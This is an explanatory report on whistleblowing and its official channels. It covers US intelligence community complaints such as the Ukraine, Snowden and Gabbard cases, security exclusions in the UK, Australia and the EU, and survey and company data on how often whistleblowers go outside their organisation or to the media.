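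Maguire did not forward the complaint within seven days. According to DeVine, White House lawyers had told him that executive privilege, a president's claimed right to withhold certain communications, covered much of it. The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) then concluded that he had no duty to forward the complaint, because a president's phone call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority.

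On 9 September the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) told the House intelligence committee in a letter that the complaint existed. News of the standoff spread, and newspapers soon reported some of the complaint's allegations. The White House released a record of the call on 25 September, and the House committee published the complaint the next day. The House impeached Trump in December.

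No one has shown that the officer went to the press, and the complaint reached the public lawfully, after the administration declassified it. Even so, its contents were public about six weeks after Atkinson received it. If Maguire had forwarded it on time, the committees might have handled it in private, at least at first. They might also have published it, since half the members of such committees have a political interest in embarrassing the sitting president.

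The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now attacks the complaint and Atkinson's handling of it. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) points out that the officer had no first-hand knowledge of the call and that Atkinson interviewed only four people. It also accuses the officer of alerting Democratic staff on the House committee before filing and hiding this from investigators. If so, the officer approached Congress before using the formal channel, though the staff worked for one of the committees to which that channel leads. The release accuses Atkinson of ensuring that the complaint leaked to the media but does not identify a leaker.

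A 2022 law settled one of the legal arguments by giving inspectors general sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, so the Justice Department can no longer overrule them on that. Agency heads still have to forward the complaint, but the law gives the employee no way to make them do it.

### Could Snowden have used the channel?

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists many classified documents. The documents revealed, among other things, that the agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. US prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since.

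Snowden says that he first raised his concerns with more than ten colleagues and superiors. The NSA released only one relevant email, from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers how executive orders ranked against statutes but made no complaint. In 2016 the House intelligence committee reported that it had found no evidence that he took his concerns to any oversight official. Both accounts could be true, because remarks to colleagues may leave no written record. But telling colleagues is a much less formal step than filing a complaint with an inspector general.

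He also argued that the official channels would not have protected him. He was largely right about reprisals but wrong about access, because as a contractor he could have used the 1998 procedure to reach the committees. Obama said in August 2013 that Snowden had had other avenues, citing his own 2012 directive, but DeVine notes that the directive never mentions contractors. The 2010 law might have given Snowden some protection for a complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general, although it was worded to protect employees.

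Snowden also had the example of Thomas Drake, an NSA executive who had taken concerns about a surveillance project to the Defense Department's inspector general and to congressional staff. Drake later spoke to a newspaper reporter, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. They dropped the serious charges the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Defenders of the official channels can fairly point out that Drake got into legal trouble only after he spoke to the press. But Snowden could also have concluded that Drake had achieved little through them.

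A complaint from Snowden would probably have failed even if nobody had punished him for it. The intelligence committees already knew about the phone records programme, and judges on a secret surveillance court had repeatedly approved it. An inspector general could easily have classed his objection as a policy disagreement. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme, but only after his leak had made a challenge in open court practical. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate intelligence committee, had warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers, but he couldn't tell them why because the details were classified.

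His critics think this shows the system working, because elected representatives with access to the secrets had made a decision and one contractor overruled them. They also object to how much he took. The House committee put the total at about 1.5 million documents and said that most concerned military and intelligence matters with no bearing on Americans' privacy. Journalists who worked with him dispute this count, but even if he took far fewer, a wish to expose the phone records programme does not explain everything he removed.

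The Ukraine complainant wanted to tell Congress something it did not know. A confidential channel that ends in Congress can serve that purpose if officials let the complaint through. Snowden wanted the public to learn something that the committees had known for years. Even a channel that works well can't satisfy a whistleblower like him, who objects to the secrecy itself.

### How many people use the channel

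The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) gives the latest figures, for October 2025 to March 2026. The office's hotline received 1,177 new contacts in that period. The office classed 318 of these as complaints, slightly more than in earlier periods, and seven as urgent concern submissions. About 120,000 people work in the agencies and programmes it oversees.

The office completed 11 investigations during the period and substantiated the allegations in two. Most complaints may have been weak, but the office also reported substantive delays in obtaining information. It has no technical access of its own to most records outside ODNI, so it often has to request them from units that are close to the people under investigation, or that those people lead.

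Nobody has a reliable total for all 18 agencies. A 2019 law required a system for notifying the office of relevant complaints made to the agencies' own watchdogs, but so far the system consists of reports that staff compile by hand from the few watchdogs that take part.

Figures on reprisals are even harder to find. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished official review of 190 reprisal claims at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had found in the whistleblower's favor in one case, after 742 days. Some of the other 189 claims were no doubt unfounded, but that figure would probably make a cautious officer hesitate to complain.

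### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The channel's lack of a deadline became important in 2025. In mid-April, an intelligence officer sent the intelligence community's inspector general a one-page complaint about the handling of a highly classified report. According to Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the officer's lawyers, the officer deliberately left the most tightly restricted information out of this first page and supplied it later, at the investigators' request and under their instructions. ODNI disputes this and blames the officer for putting highly classified intelligence in the intake form.

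The officer alleged that, for political purposes, someone had restricted the report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The first allegation concerned Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence. As director, she also had to tell the officer how to contact Congress securely.

On 6 June, Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, wrote that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not determine whether they appeared credible. This opened the direct route, and the officer asked for security directions that day. Three days later, Johnson received new evidence and concluded that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second. The officer's lawyers say nobody told their client about the new finding until February 2026, although the statute requires notice within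 three days of each action.

Johnson's office asked ODNI for the directions at least once a month and did not get them. Christopher Fox, a former adviser to Gabbard, became inspector general in October. In a letter to Congress described in Bertrand (2026), *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, Fox wrote that ODNI's general counsel had blamed the complaint's complex classification for the delay. In December Gabbard told Fox that she had been unaware of the request and would deal with it as soon as practicable. According to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*, Fox also cited the autumn's government shutdown and the change of inspector general.

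The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence on 2 February 2026. The next day the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive briefings, could read a heavily redacted copy. Within about a week newspapers were describing the intelligence behind it. Nextgov/FCW, which could not verify these reports, summarises them in *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). The Guardian, citing the officer's lawyer, described a phone call intercepted by the NSA in which two foreign intelligence figures discussed someone close to Trump. People familiar with the matter told other newspapers that the conversation partly concerned Iran.

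ODNI says Gabbard acted lawfully at every stage. The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees rejected the complaint, and one called it an attempt to smear her, according to Newsday (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, replied that the law had required ODNI to send the complaint within 21 days. That figure combines the 14-day and seven-day periods, which fits a complaint that an inspector general has found credible, but Johnson had not found this one credible. On the direct route, ODNI's lawyer pointed out that the law sets no deadline for security directions, and the officer's lawyers conceded that this might be technically correct.

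At the end of February the officer still had no directions. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, includes a letter stating that ODNI had refused to show the Gang of Eight the full intelligence report, citing executive privilege. ODNI had also warned the officer's lawyer that either of them could face criminal charges for revealing classified material in a briefing to Congress, Newsday reported.

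The delay kept the information secret for about eight months. A supporter of strict secrecy could count that as containment, but the delay also kept the information from the committees Congress had chosen to receive it. After that, the delay itself became the news story, and more people had reason to ask what the complaint contained. Nobody has established who gave the newspapers the details of the intercepted call, or whether a prompt briefing would have prevented the leak.

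### Watchdogs and whistleblowers at risk

Several events since 2025 have made the channel look riskier. Trump has dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general (Newhouse 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*), and in 2025 his administration withheld funding for the council that coordinates their work. In May 2025 Gabbard placed one of her senior advisers in the office handling the complaint about her. Her spokeswoman said the adviser had found evidence of politicisation there. In *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, Greenblatt called it deeply problematic to put people with evident political loyalties in a watchdog's office.

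In April 2026 Gabbard's office asked the Justice Department to investigate the Ukraine complaint and how the inspector general, Atkinson, had handled it. Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment*, note that such referrals are rare for a whistleblower or an inspector general. Trump had already dismissed Atkinson in 2020. A referral is only a request to investigate, and Gabbard left the Justice Department to decide which laws might apply. But an officer deciding whether to use the channel must now consider that a later administration may treat the complaint as a crime.

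Some people still use official routes. In October 2026, lawyers for Jill Fields, a former FBI intelligence analyst, emailed two senators the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026). It alleges that officials ordered investigations of people protesting immigration raids solely because of protected speech, and that Fields suffered reprisals after objecting internally. Because the lawyers sent it by email, it presumably contains nothing classified, and it is now on one senator's website. Legislators can publish what whistleblowers send them, so information may reach the public without anyone going to a journalist.

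### Security exclusions in the UK, Australia and the EU

The UK, Australia and the EU also withdraw protection for public disclosures when state secrets are involved, even though each protects some ordinary workers who go to the press.

In the UK, section 193 of the Employment Rights Act excludes people who work for the intelligence agencies from the whistleblowing rules. Other officials lose protection if their disclosure is a crime, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes many disclosures by officials criminal. Current and former members of the security and intelligence services commit an offence if they reveal anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. For most other officials and government contractors, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging, but the Act gives no one a public interest defence.

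David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic security service MI5, challenged this law in court. In 1997 he had given classified documents to the Mail on Sunday, alleging incompetence and wrongdoing in the service. He argued that the Act breached his right to freedom of expression because it did not let a jury consider the public interest. In *R v Shayler* (2002) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously ruled against him.

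The judges reasoned that the ban was not absolute because Shayler could have taken concerns about illegality to the police or the Attorney General, among others, without permission. He could also have asked for authorisation to tell anyone else, and challenged a refusal in court. He did not seek authorisation before going to the newspaper. A jury convicted him later that year, and he was sentenced to six months in prison.

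The ruling allows the state to forbid officers to go to the press because they can use the inner tiers instead. But the judges had no evidence of how well those tiers worked, since Shayler had not fully used them. An officer who sought authorisation would be asking the service for permission to disclose information that could embarrass it. If the service refused, a court reviewing the decision would probably give great weight to its view of the danger.

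Prosecutors do not pursue every case they could. Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in 2003 about a US plan to spy on United Nations delegates before the Iraq war. She admitted the leak, but prosecutors offered no evidence at her trial in 2004 and she went free. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate officials' concerns, but the National Security Act 2023 created neither.

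Australia's public-sector whistleblowing law allows some officials to go public, but not with intelligence information, even in an emergency. They can report to their own agency or to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. David McBride, an army lawyer, complained internally before giving classified documents to the public broadcaster ABC. In 2017 the ABC used them to report on alleged unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. McBride tried to rely on the whistleblowing law but gave up after the government claimed secrecy over evidence he wanted to use. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years and eight months in prison.

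McBride had complained that commanders were investigating soldiers too zealously. The journalists found a different and arguably more important story in his documents. That was good for the public, but it also shows how little control a leaker has over what others do with the material.

The EU directive leaves national security to member governments, so a country can comply fully whether or not it gives its intelligence staff a right to go public. The European Court of Human Rights offers some limited protection. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), it ruled for an intelligence officer who had held a press conference to reveal illegal phone tapping. He had first told his superior and then a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service, and the committee member advised him to go public. The court found that Romania had no effective channel for his concern. *Shayler* and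 *Bucur* are consistent if the test is whether the inner tiers work, but an officer has to guess how a court will judge those tiers before deciding whom to tell.

### Leaks that never happened

These famous cases are a poor sample, because officers stay anonymous when their complaints lead to quiet corrections or when they give up. Fox told Congress that only one earlier urgent concern, in 2020, had contained information so sensitive that someone had to deliver it to Congress by hand. If officials resolved that complaint properly, it may be the best example of containment in this history, even though the public would know almost nothing about it.

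Suppose the office receives 14 urgent concerns a year, double the latest six-month figure, and one of them ends up in the press. Newspapers would cover only that one. The channel's apparent success rate of 93 per cent would not show how many leaks it prevented, because the other 13 concerns could include some from people who would never have called a reporter. If only two of the 14 people would ever have considered leaking, the channel could have prevented at most two leaks.

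The Ukraine and Gabbard complaints both became news after the Director's office held them back. This fits the idea that blocked channels cause leaks, although complaints that go through without delay rarely become news. It is also unclear whether the complainants were the sources. When an official holds back a complaint, the inspector general's staff, lawyers, legislators and their aides all learn of the dispute, and any of them might talk to reporters.

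Changes in the law offer a better test in principle. If protection reduces leaks, leaks by contractors should have fallen after January 2018 relative to leaks by employees, whose legal protection changed little at that time. Researchers would need to separate whistleblowing from leaks made for money, vanity or a foreign government, and allow for changes in how hard agencies look for leakers.

The intelligence community's inspector general should hold some of the necessary records. The office receives whistleblowers' complaints, and since December 2017 agencies have had to notify it within seven business days of opening a preliminary inquiry into a suspected leak. In its 2026 report, the office acknowledged that agencies needed to improve their compliance. The details of the notifications are in the report's classified version.

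## How often whistleblowers go outside their organisation

Most people who report wrongdoing at work tell only their employer, and roughly one in a hundred ever goes to the media. These figures come from studies in the UK, Australia and New Zealand that record whom each person told. None of the studies covered AI companies. Some count people while others count attempts to report, so their percentages are not always directly comparable.

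### Callers to a UK advice line

Public Concern at Work, a UK charity, ran a free advice line for workers who had seen wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) used its advisers' notes on 1,000 callers from August 2009 to December 2010 to record whom each caller had told in their first four attempts to raise the concern. Of these callers, 132 had not yet raised it. The other 868 had made 1,516 attempts between them, of which 80.7 per cent were internal, 16.6 per cent external and 2.7 per cent to a trade union.

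| Attempt | People | Internal | External | Union | Media (part of external) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% | 4 people |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% | 2 people |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% | 2 people |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% | 2 people |

The media counts come from an earlier report on the same cases, *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, 2013). They total ten of 1,514 attempts (the two publications' totals differ slightly), or 0.7 per cent. Regulators received 118 attempts, and bodies such as the police, members of parliament and campaign groups received 97. The other 27 external attempts went to unknown or miscellaneous recipients, including customers, funders and the caller's own colleagues. Without those 27, the external share falls to about 15 per cent.

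These figures are shares of attempts, so a caller who told a regulator and then the police counts twice. If each caller is counted once, the same data show that roughly 18 to 26 per cent of the 868 had gone outside their organisation by the time of their last call. At least 158 had last raised their concern with a regulator or another outside body, and no more than 225 can have gone to one at any stage. At most ten callers, or 1.2 per cent, had gone to the media.

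People rarely phone an advice line when their employer has fixed the problem, so the callers had probably had worse experiences than most whistleblowers. That would make outside reporting look more common than it is. But the charity may also have missed later approaches to regulators or reporters, because more than three-quarters of callers first phoned after one or two attempts to raise their concern, and it learned the final outcome in only 62 cases. Its advisers also helped callers stay within the law's protection, which might not matter to someone planning an anonymous leak. Only 12 of the 1,000 callers worked in science or technology, while 29 per cent worked in health or social care.

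Vandekerckhove and James (2013) looked at the same cases in *Submission to the Call for Evidence on The Whistleblowing Framework* and concluded that far too many people kept raising concerns inside their organisation. In a tiered regime, a regulator should step in when an employer fails to act, but about 60 per cent of third attempts still went to the employer.

### Two Australian surveys

The first large Australian project, Whistling While They Work, surveyed 7,663 public officials in 118 agencies in 2006 and 2007. In the resulting book, *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown 2008), Donkin, Smith and Brown traced where officials reported public-interest wrongdoing when reporting it was not part of their job. About 97 per cent of these officials first reported the wrongdoing inside their agency, and about 90 per cent never went outside it. About six people, or 0.7 per cent,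 told a journalist, and the journalist was on average the ninth recipient of the report.

The researchers also surveyed whistleblowers in 15 of the agencies in more depth. These 144 people had told an average of 4.3 recipients each, compared with 1.9 in the main survey, which suggests that their cases were more complicated. Of the 144, 13.2 per cent had told a member of parliament and 6.3 per cent had told a journalist. The 6.3 per cent is only nine people, but it is nine times the rate in the main survey. The share who go to the media therefore depends heavily on how many complicated cases a sample contains.

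The main survey reached only serving officials, so it missed people who had resigned or lost their jobs. Donkin and colleagues had no data on those people. They accepted that more of them might have gone outside their organisation, but thought this was unlikely to change the overall picture much.

Stated intentions are also a poor guide to what whistleblowers do. In an earlier survey by Zipparo, which the chapter cites, a third of public-sector respondents in New South Wales said they would rather report corruption to an outsider first. Only about 3 per cent of the whistleblowers in the later survey had gone to an outsider first.

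The second project, Whistling While They Work 2, added companies and non-profits. In 2017 and 2018 its researchers surveyed 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. According to *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019), 72 per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing did so only inside their organisation, 26 per cent both inside and outside, and 2 per cent only outside. About 16 per cent had gone to a regulator at some stage.

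In the same survey, about 20 per cent of people who reported wrongdoing had made what Brown calls a "public" report. These were mostly reports to unions, professional associations and industry bodies, which 876 people had approached. A union official may take up a member's complaint with the employer without publishing it. Only 37 people, about 1 per cent, had gone directly to a journalist, a media organisation or a public website. Counting the whole 20 per cent as leaks would overstate disclosure to the media more than twentyfold.

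Among whistleblowers in private and non-profit organisations, 81 per cent reported only internally, compared with 66 per cent in the public sector. Much of the gap comes from public servants' greater use of unions and professional bodies. The 81 per cent figure is the closer comparison for a frontier AI company, though the sample included only ten private or non-profit organisations.

The share of whistleblowers who stayed inside their organisation fell from 90 per cent in the first project to 72 per cent in the second, but the two figures cover different kinds of complaint, so the fall does not mean that Australians had become keener to go outside. The first figure leaves out complaints that were purely about bullying, promotion or other workplace grievances, which people probably take to unions more often. These made up about a third of the reports in the later survey. Even if all 37 people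 who went to the media had raised matters of public interest, they would be 1.1 per cent of those who reported such matters.

Brown thinks the later sample was probably unrepresentative, because most of the organisations that took part were already committed to good whistleblowing procedures. In that sample, about 69 per cent of people who had seen wrongdoing reported it, whereas most studies find that around half do.

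### From witnesses to the media

The second Australian survey counted all respondents who had seen wrongdoing, including those who told nobody, so its figures show how many people drop out at each stage. Of the 17,778 respondents, 7,326 had seen wrongdoing and 5,055 had reported it. The researchers knew the reporting paths of 4,291 of those who reported, and the right-hand column below assumes that the rest behaved in the same way.

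| Stage | In the survey | Per 1,000 witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Saw wrongdoing | 7,326 people | 1,000 |
| Reported it to anyone | 5,055 people | 690 |
| Went outside at any stage | 28% of reporters | 193 |
| Went to a regulator at any stage | 16% of reporters | 110 |
| Went to the media or a public website | 37 people | 5 or 6 |

The 193 people who went outside their organisation include the 110 who went to a regulator, some of whom may also have gone to the media. About 1 per cent of the people who reported wrongdoing went to the media, compared with about half a per cent (one in 200) of those who witnessed it and a fifth of a per cent of everyone surveyed. The figure for witnesses is the most relevant to a company that wants to know how many of its employees might leak something they have seen.

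That estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If people who report wrongdoing went to journalists as often as the 144 Australian officials with more complicated cases did, about 43 of every 1,000 witnesses would talk to a journalist. A workplace where fewer people report anything might have fewer media disclosures, or more if frustrated staff skip internal reporting.

The largest drop-off comes at the start. About 310 of every 1,000 witnesses reported to nobody, about 60 times as many as went to the media. Leaks are rare partly because so many people never raise the problem.

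Even a low rate may matter when the information is dangerous. If 400 people at an AI company know of a serious problem, a rate of one in 200 would mean two media disclosures. Either disclosure could give a hazardous test result to people who would misuse it. But the survey counted recipients and did not measure how sensitive the information was, so the 37 people may have revealed little that could help anyone do harm.

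### Why people take a concern further

Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 whistleblowers in the United States for a study published in 1999 and found that many had become whistleblowers almost by accident. As Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarise the study, these employees told their line manager and then senior management, expecting each to put things right. They considered outside authorities only after both attempts had failed.

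Whistleblowers most often try again because nobody acted on their concern. The advisers' notes covered the result of the first attempt in 639 of the UK cases. In 84 per cent of these, the caller said that nothing had happened or had little faith in the investigation. After the second attempt, the figure was 75 per cent of 288 cases. These are the callers' own judgments, and some employers may have acted without telling them. Someone who hears nothing may still try again, because they can't tell that the company is dealing with the problem.

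In Skivenes and Trygstad's study of public-sector whistleblowing in Norway, about 36 per cent of the whistleblowers reported again after the first recipient had neither improved the situation nor explained it. An employer might therefore prevent some escalation by giving an honest explanation. This could satisfy some people who have misunderstood what they saw, though it is unlikely to satisfy those who have understood it correctly and object to it.

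Retaliation can also make people more determined. Rothschild and Miethe found that when managers tried to discredit or punish employees, many became convinced that they were right and fought on, partly to clear their own names. Punishment was common among the UK callers who described an actual response from management. After the first attempt, 24 per cent of them had lost their job and only 7 per cent described support. After the third, 32 per cent had lost their job, although that figure covers just 54 people.

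Some UK callers responded to retaliation by staying inside the organisation and filing a formal grievance, a complaint to the employer that usually included their own treatment. In the charity's count, grievances made up 36 of the 84 third attempts to raise a concern internally. Much of the apparent loyalty at that stage may therefore come from people trying to save their jobs.

It is also hard to tell whether retaliation leads people to report outside their organisation or results from their doing so. In the second Australian project, people who had reported externally suffered at least a third more repercussions than those who reported only internally. Brown allows for both explanations.

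Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that whistleblowers look for a more independent recipient with each attempt. In their data, the share of attempts directed to a line manager fell from 52 per cent on the first attempt to 14 per cent on the second, while the share directed to higher management rose from 22 to 33 per cent. The share going to a regulator rose from 4 per cent of first attempts to about 20 per cent of third attempts, while the share going to specialist internal channels, such as audit teams and hotlines, rose from 4 to 14 per cent.

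The callers had some reason to go outside their organisation. Only 11 per cent of those who went first to a line manager said that the wrongdoing had stopped or that they had high hopes of an investigation. Among those who went first to a regulator, 53 per cent said so, though this was only 19 people. Regulators may also have received stronger complaints.

Independence does not explain every move, however. Grievance procedures, which the employer runs, were the most common choice on the third attempt. Three callers went from higher management to a specialist channel and then back to higher management, which suggests that they still expected the people at the top to act in good faith. People also tend to use hotlines late. Only 12 of the 66 callers whose last recipient was a specialist channel had gone straight to it, so in most cases a manager probably already knew who had complained, which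 made a promise of confidentiality much less useful.

Seniority may affect who talks to the press. Two of the four UK callers who went to the media first were executives, although executives made up only 22 of the 868 callers. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but senior staff often know more secrets than junior staff.

Whistleblowers who went outside their organisation also tended to trust management less. In a study of Australian officials who reported wrongdoing when doing so was not part of their normal duties, those who reported only internally rated their trust in management at an average of 3.2 on a five-point scale, while those who also reported externally rated it at 2.6. Donkin and colleagues think the officials probably lost trust because of how managers handled their first report, but they measured trust only afterwards, so they could not rule out that distrustful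 people were readier to go outside from the start. They found little sign that the external reporters were simply disgruntled. Those officials scored higher than internal reporters on initiative and on helping colleagues, though lower on loyalty to the organisation.

### People who stay inside without a solution

Brown concludes that Australian institutions hardly face a crisis of leaks, and that outside reporting is more likely to be too rare than too common. The numbers support the first point, but they don't show that internal channels keep information out of the press.

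Many people who report only inside their organisation have not had a good outcome. In the second Australian project, 42 per cent of reporters said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly, but only 28 per cent had gone outside. At least 14 per cent, or about one reporter in seven, must therefore have been treated badly and stayed inside. Brown also notes that many people went no further although nobody had dealt with the wrongdoing. Some may have decided that the matter was not worth another fight, and others may have been afraid.

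Most people who report internally would not necessarily have gone to a journalist if there had been no internal channel. Donkin and colleagues argue that officials who are unwilling to report internally mostly keep quiet. In their survey, 29 per cent of those who saw very or extremely serious wrongdoing did not report it or deal with it in any other way, and did not say that anyone else had reported it. A new channel might therefore bring in many concerns from people who would otherwise have said nothing, without preventing any leaks.

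Internal reporting also includes much more than reports through the channels that whistleblowing laws require. In the first Australian project, 84 per cent of whistleblowers went up the management chain, while fewer than 10 per cent used a specialist unit. In the UK cases, specialist channels received 107 of the 1,514 attempts, or 7 per cent. Most people told a boss, as they might have done without a whistleblowing policy.

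The 81 per cent of private-sector whistleblowers who reported only internally may have done so as much because of legal risk as because they were satisfied with their employer. Australia's protection for company staff who go to the press took effect in July 2019, after the second project's survey.

All these studies also depend on what people were willing to admit. An employee who has secretly given documents to a reporter has good reason not to report it in a workplace survey, even if the researchers promise anonymity. The true share going to the media could therefore be higher than 1 per cent, and the error would be largest for the leaks that companies most want to prevent.

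One finding fits the rival prediction that reporting channels increase outside disclosure. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service in which people who had followed their employer's whistleblowing procedure were more likely to go outside the organisation when the internal response failed.

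## Whether better channels reduce outside disclosure

It is still unclear whether better reporting channels reduce disclosure to the press. Researchers have linked internal channels and healthy workplace cultures to fewer reports outside the organisation, but they have mostly asked people what they remember or would do, and have rarely counted disclosures to journalists. Even IZA World of Labor, which endorses the claim that internal channels keep reports inside the organisation, reports that about 60 per cent of empirical studies of internal whistleblowing put hypothetical scenarios to people, who may behave differently in real life.

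The containment claim is causal, so to test it, researchers need to know how many people made outside disclosures when they had a good channel and how many would have done so without it. Nobody can observe the same company with and without the channel at the same time, so researchers compare different companies, or one company at different times. Either comparison can mislead, because companies differ in much more than their channels, and much else can change at a company over time.

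### Following the procedure in the NHS

The NHS finding looks like evidence against the claim. In 2014, Lewis and Vandekerckhove surveyed health workers for an official review of how the NHS treated staff who spoke up (*Does Following A Whistleblowing Procedure Make A Difference?*, 2015). They received 15,120 responses from staff of NHS trusts, which run hospitals, and 4,644 from staff in primary care, such as family doctors' practices and pharmacies.

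About 35 per cent of the trust respondents had raised a concern about wrongdoing, and 36.5 per cent of those had used their employer's whistleblowing procedure. Among trust staff, 10.9 per cent had taken their concern outside, and people who had used the procedure were the most likely to do so. In primary care, 42 per cent had taken their concern outside, and people who did not know whether a procedure existed were the least likely to do so.

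This does not mean that the procedures caused staff to report outside. Lewis and Vandekerckhove, who read 21 trusts' policies, suggest that staff may have followed the procedure to its last step. All but one of the policies named outside bodies that staff could contact. A few mentioned members of parliament or the media, while others warned against "rash disclosures" to the press. People with serious concerns may also be more likely to use a formal procedure and to persist when it fails.

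Staff who had not used a procedure, or were unsure whether one existed, were the least satisfied with the internal response. So a procedure may satisfy some people and show the others where to go next. In both surveys, the main reason people gave for going outside was that they lacked confidence in the internal procedure.

Of the 274 trust staff who said which outside bodies they had approached, 38 per cent named a trade union, 35 per cent a professional body, 24 per cent a health regulator and 1.8 per cent, or about five people, the media. About three people in primary care also named the media. These roughly eight people are too few to show whether following a procedure makes someone more or less likely to go to the media.

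The sample was also self-selected. Each trust's chief executive decided how to publicise the survey, and some apparently didn't publicise it at all. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, which would make outside disclosure look more common than it was.

### What executives remember

The most direct support for the containment claim is more than thirty years old. It comes from an early-1990s survey of almost 300 human resources executives at private companies about how their employees disclosed wrongdoing. Executives whose companies had adopted an internal disclosure policy reported significantly more internal disclosures and significantly fewer external ones afterwards.

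The executives were relying on memory to compare the present with a period that might have been years earlier, and some had probably helped to write the policy. They also knew much more about internal disclosures than external ones. An internal complaint often reaches a personnel manager, but the company may never learn of a confidential tip to a regulator or an anonymous call to a newspaper.

Timing can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Companies often write one after a scandal, when outside disclosures are unusually high. Suppose a company that normally has two outside disclosures a year has six in one year and then adopts a policy. The next year it will probably have about two again, even if the policy has no effect. Its executives would correctly remember a large fall and might credit the policy for it.

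A comparison with companies that had no policy would help to rule this out. The survey included some, and they had fewer internal disclosures than the companies with policies. But the published summary does not compare external disclosures between the two groups, which is the comparison that matters for containment.

### Busy hotlines and quieter companies

Company records don't depend on memory. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from a firm that supplies the reporting systems. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

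The two researchers' accounts differ on whether these companies also had fewer reports to outsiders. In their 2018 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, they reported no association between use of the systems and whistleblowing to regulators. In a later article for Security Magazine, Welch wrote that companies with busier hotlines had fewer reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. He also reported that companies that actively used their hotlines had 46 per cent fewer negative news stories.

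The abstract of the 2020 paper mentions only the fines and lawsuits, not either claim about external reports. Welch's article gives no figure for the fall in reports to OSHA, so that result needs confirmation. Some of the difference may come from the data, since the 2018 summary covers just over 900 companies and the later article covers roughly 5,000.

If busier hotlines do go with fewer outside reports, it may be because hotlines let managers fix problems early, as Stubben and Welch believe. But it may also be because well-run companies have both busier hotlines and less wrongdoing to disclose. In the 2018 summary, the heavier users were more profitable, while companies with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings used their systems less.

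Outside disclosures may also reduce hotline use. When a scandal reaches the newspapers, employees may conclude that the hotline is useless and stop calling it. A researcher would then find low hotline use alongside many outside disclosures, even though the disclosures came first. Stubben and Welch partly addressed this by looking at later outcomes. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely companies vary) had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years, and settlements that were 20.4 per cent smaller in total. But bad management can last longer than three years, so it could explain both low hotline use and the later lawsuits.

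Companies with more wrongdoing would tend to have both more hotline reports and more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which differences in wrongdoing would not easily explain. However, every company in their data had a reporting system, so they could compare heavy use with light use but not measure the effect of introducing a system.

The negative news figure is the closest of these measures to leaks, but it is only a rough proxy. Most bad press has nothing to do with whistleblowers, since a company can get it for poor quarterly results or a faulty product.

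### Written policies and workplace culture

Managers' support may affect outside disclosure more than formal policy does. Sims and Keenan (1998), in *Predictors of external whistleblowing*, found that supervisor support, informal policies, gender and the employee's ideals significantly predicted whether employees would report wrongdoing to an outsider. Formal policies, job satisfaction and commitment to the organisation did not.

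The finding about supervisors may not show that their support keeps employees from going outside. Muel Kaptein, a Dutch professor of business ethics, describes the formal policies in that research as ones that support external whistleblowing. If the questions about supervisors were similar, a supportive supervisor could be one who would back an employee for going to a regulator. The result would then show only that employees care what their boss thinks.

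Kaptein's *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing* (2009) offers better evidence that culture matters. In 2008 he surveyed 5,065 employees of American organisations with at least 200 staff. They rated eight aspects of their organisation's ethical culture and said how far they agreed that they would respond to wrongdoing in various ways, including telling someone outside the organisation.

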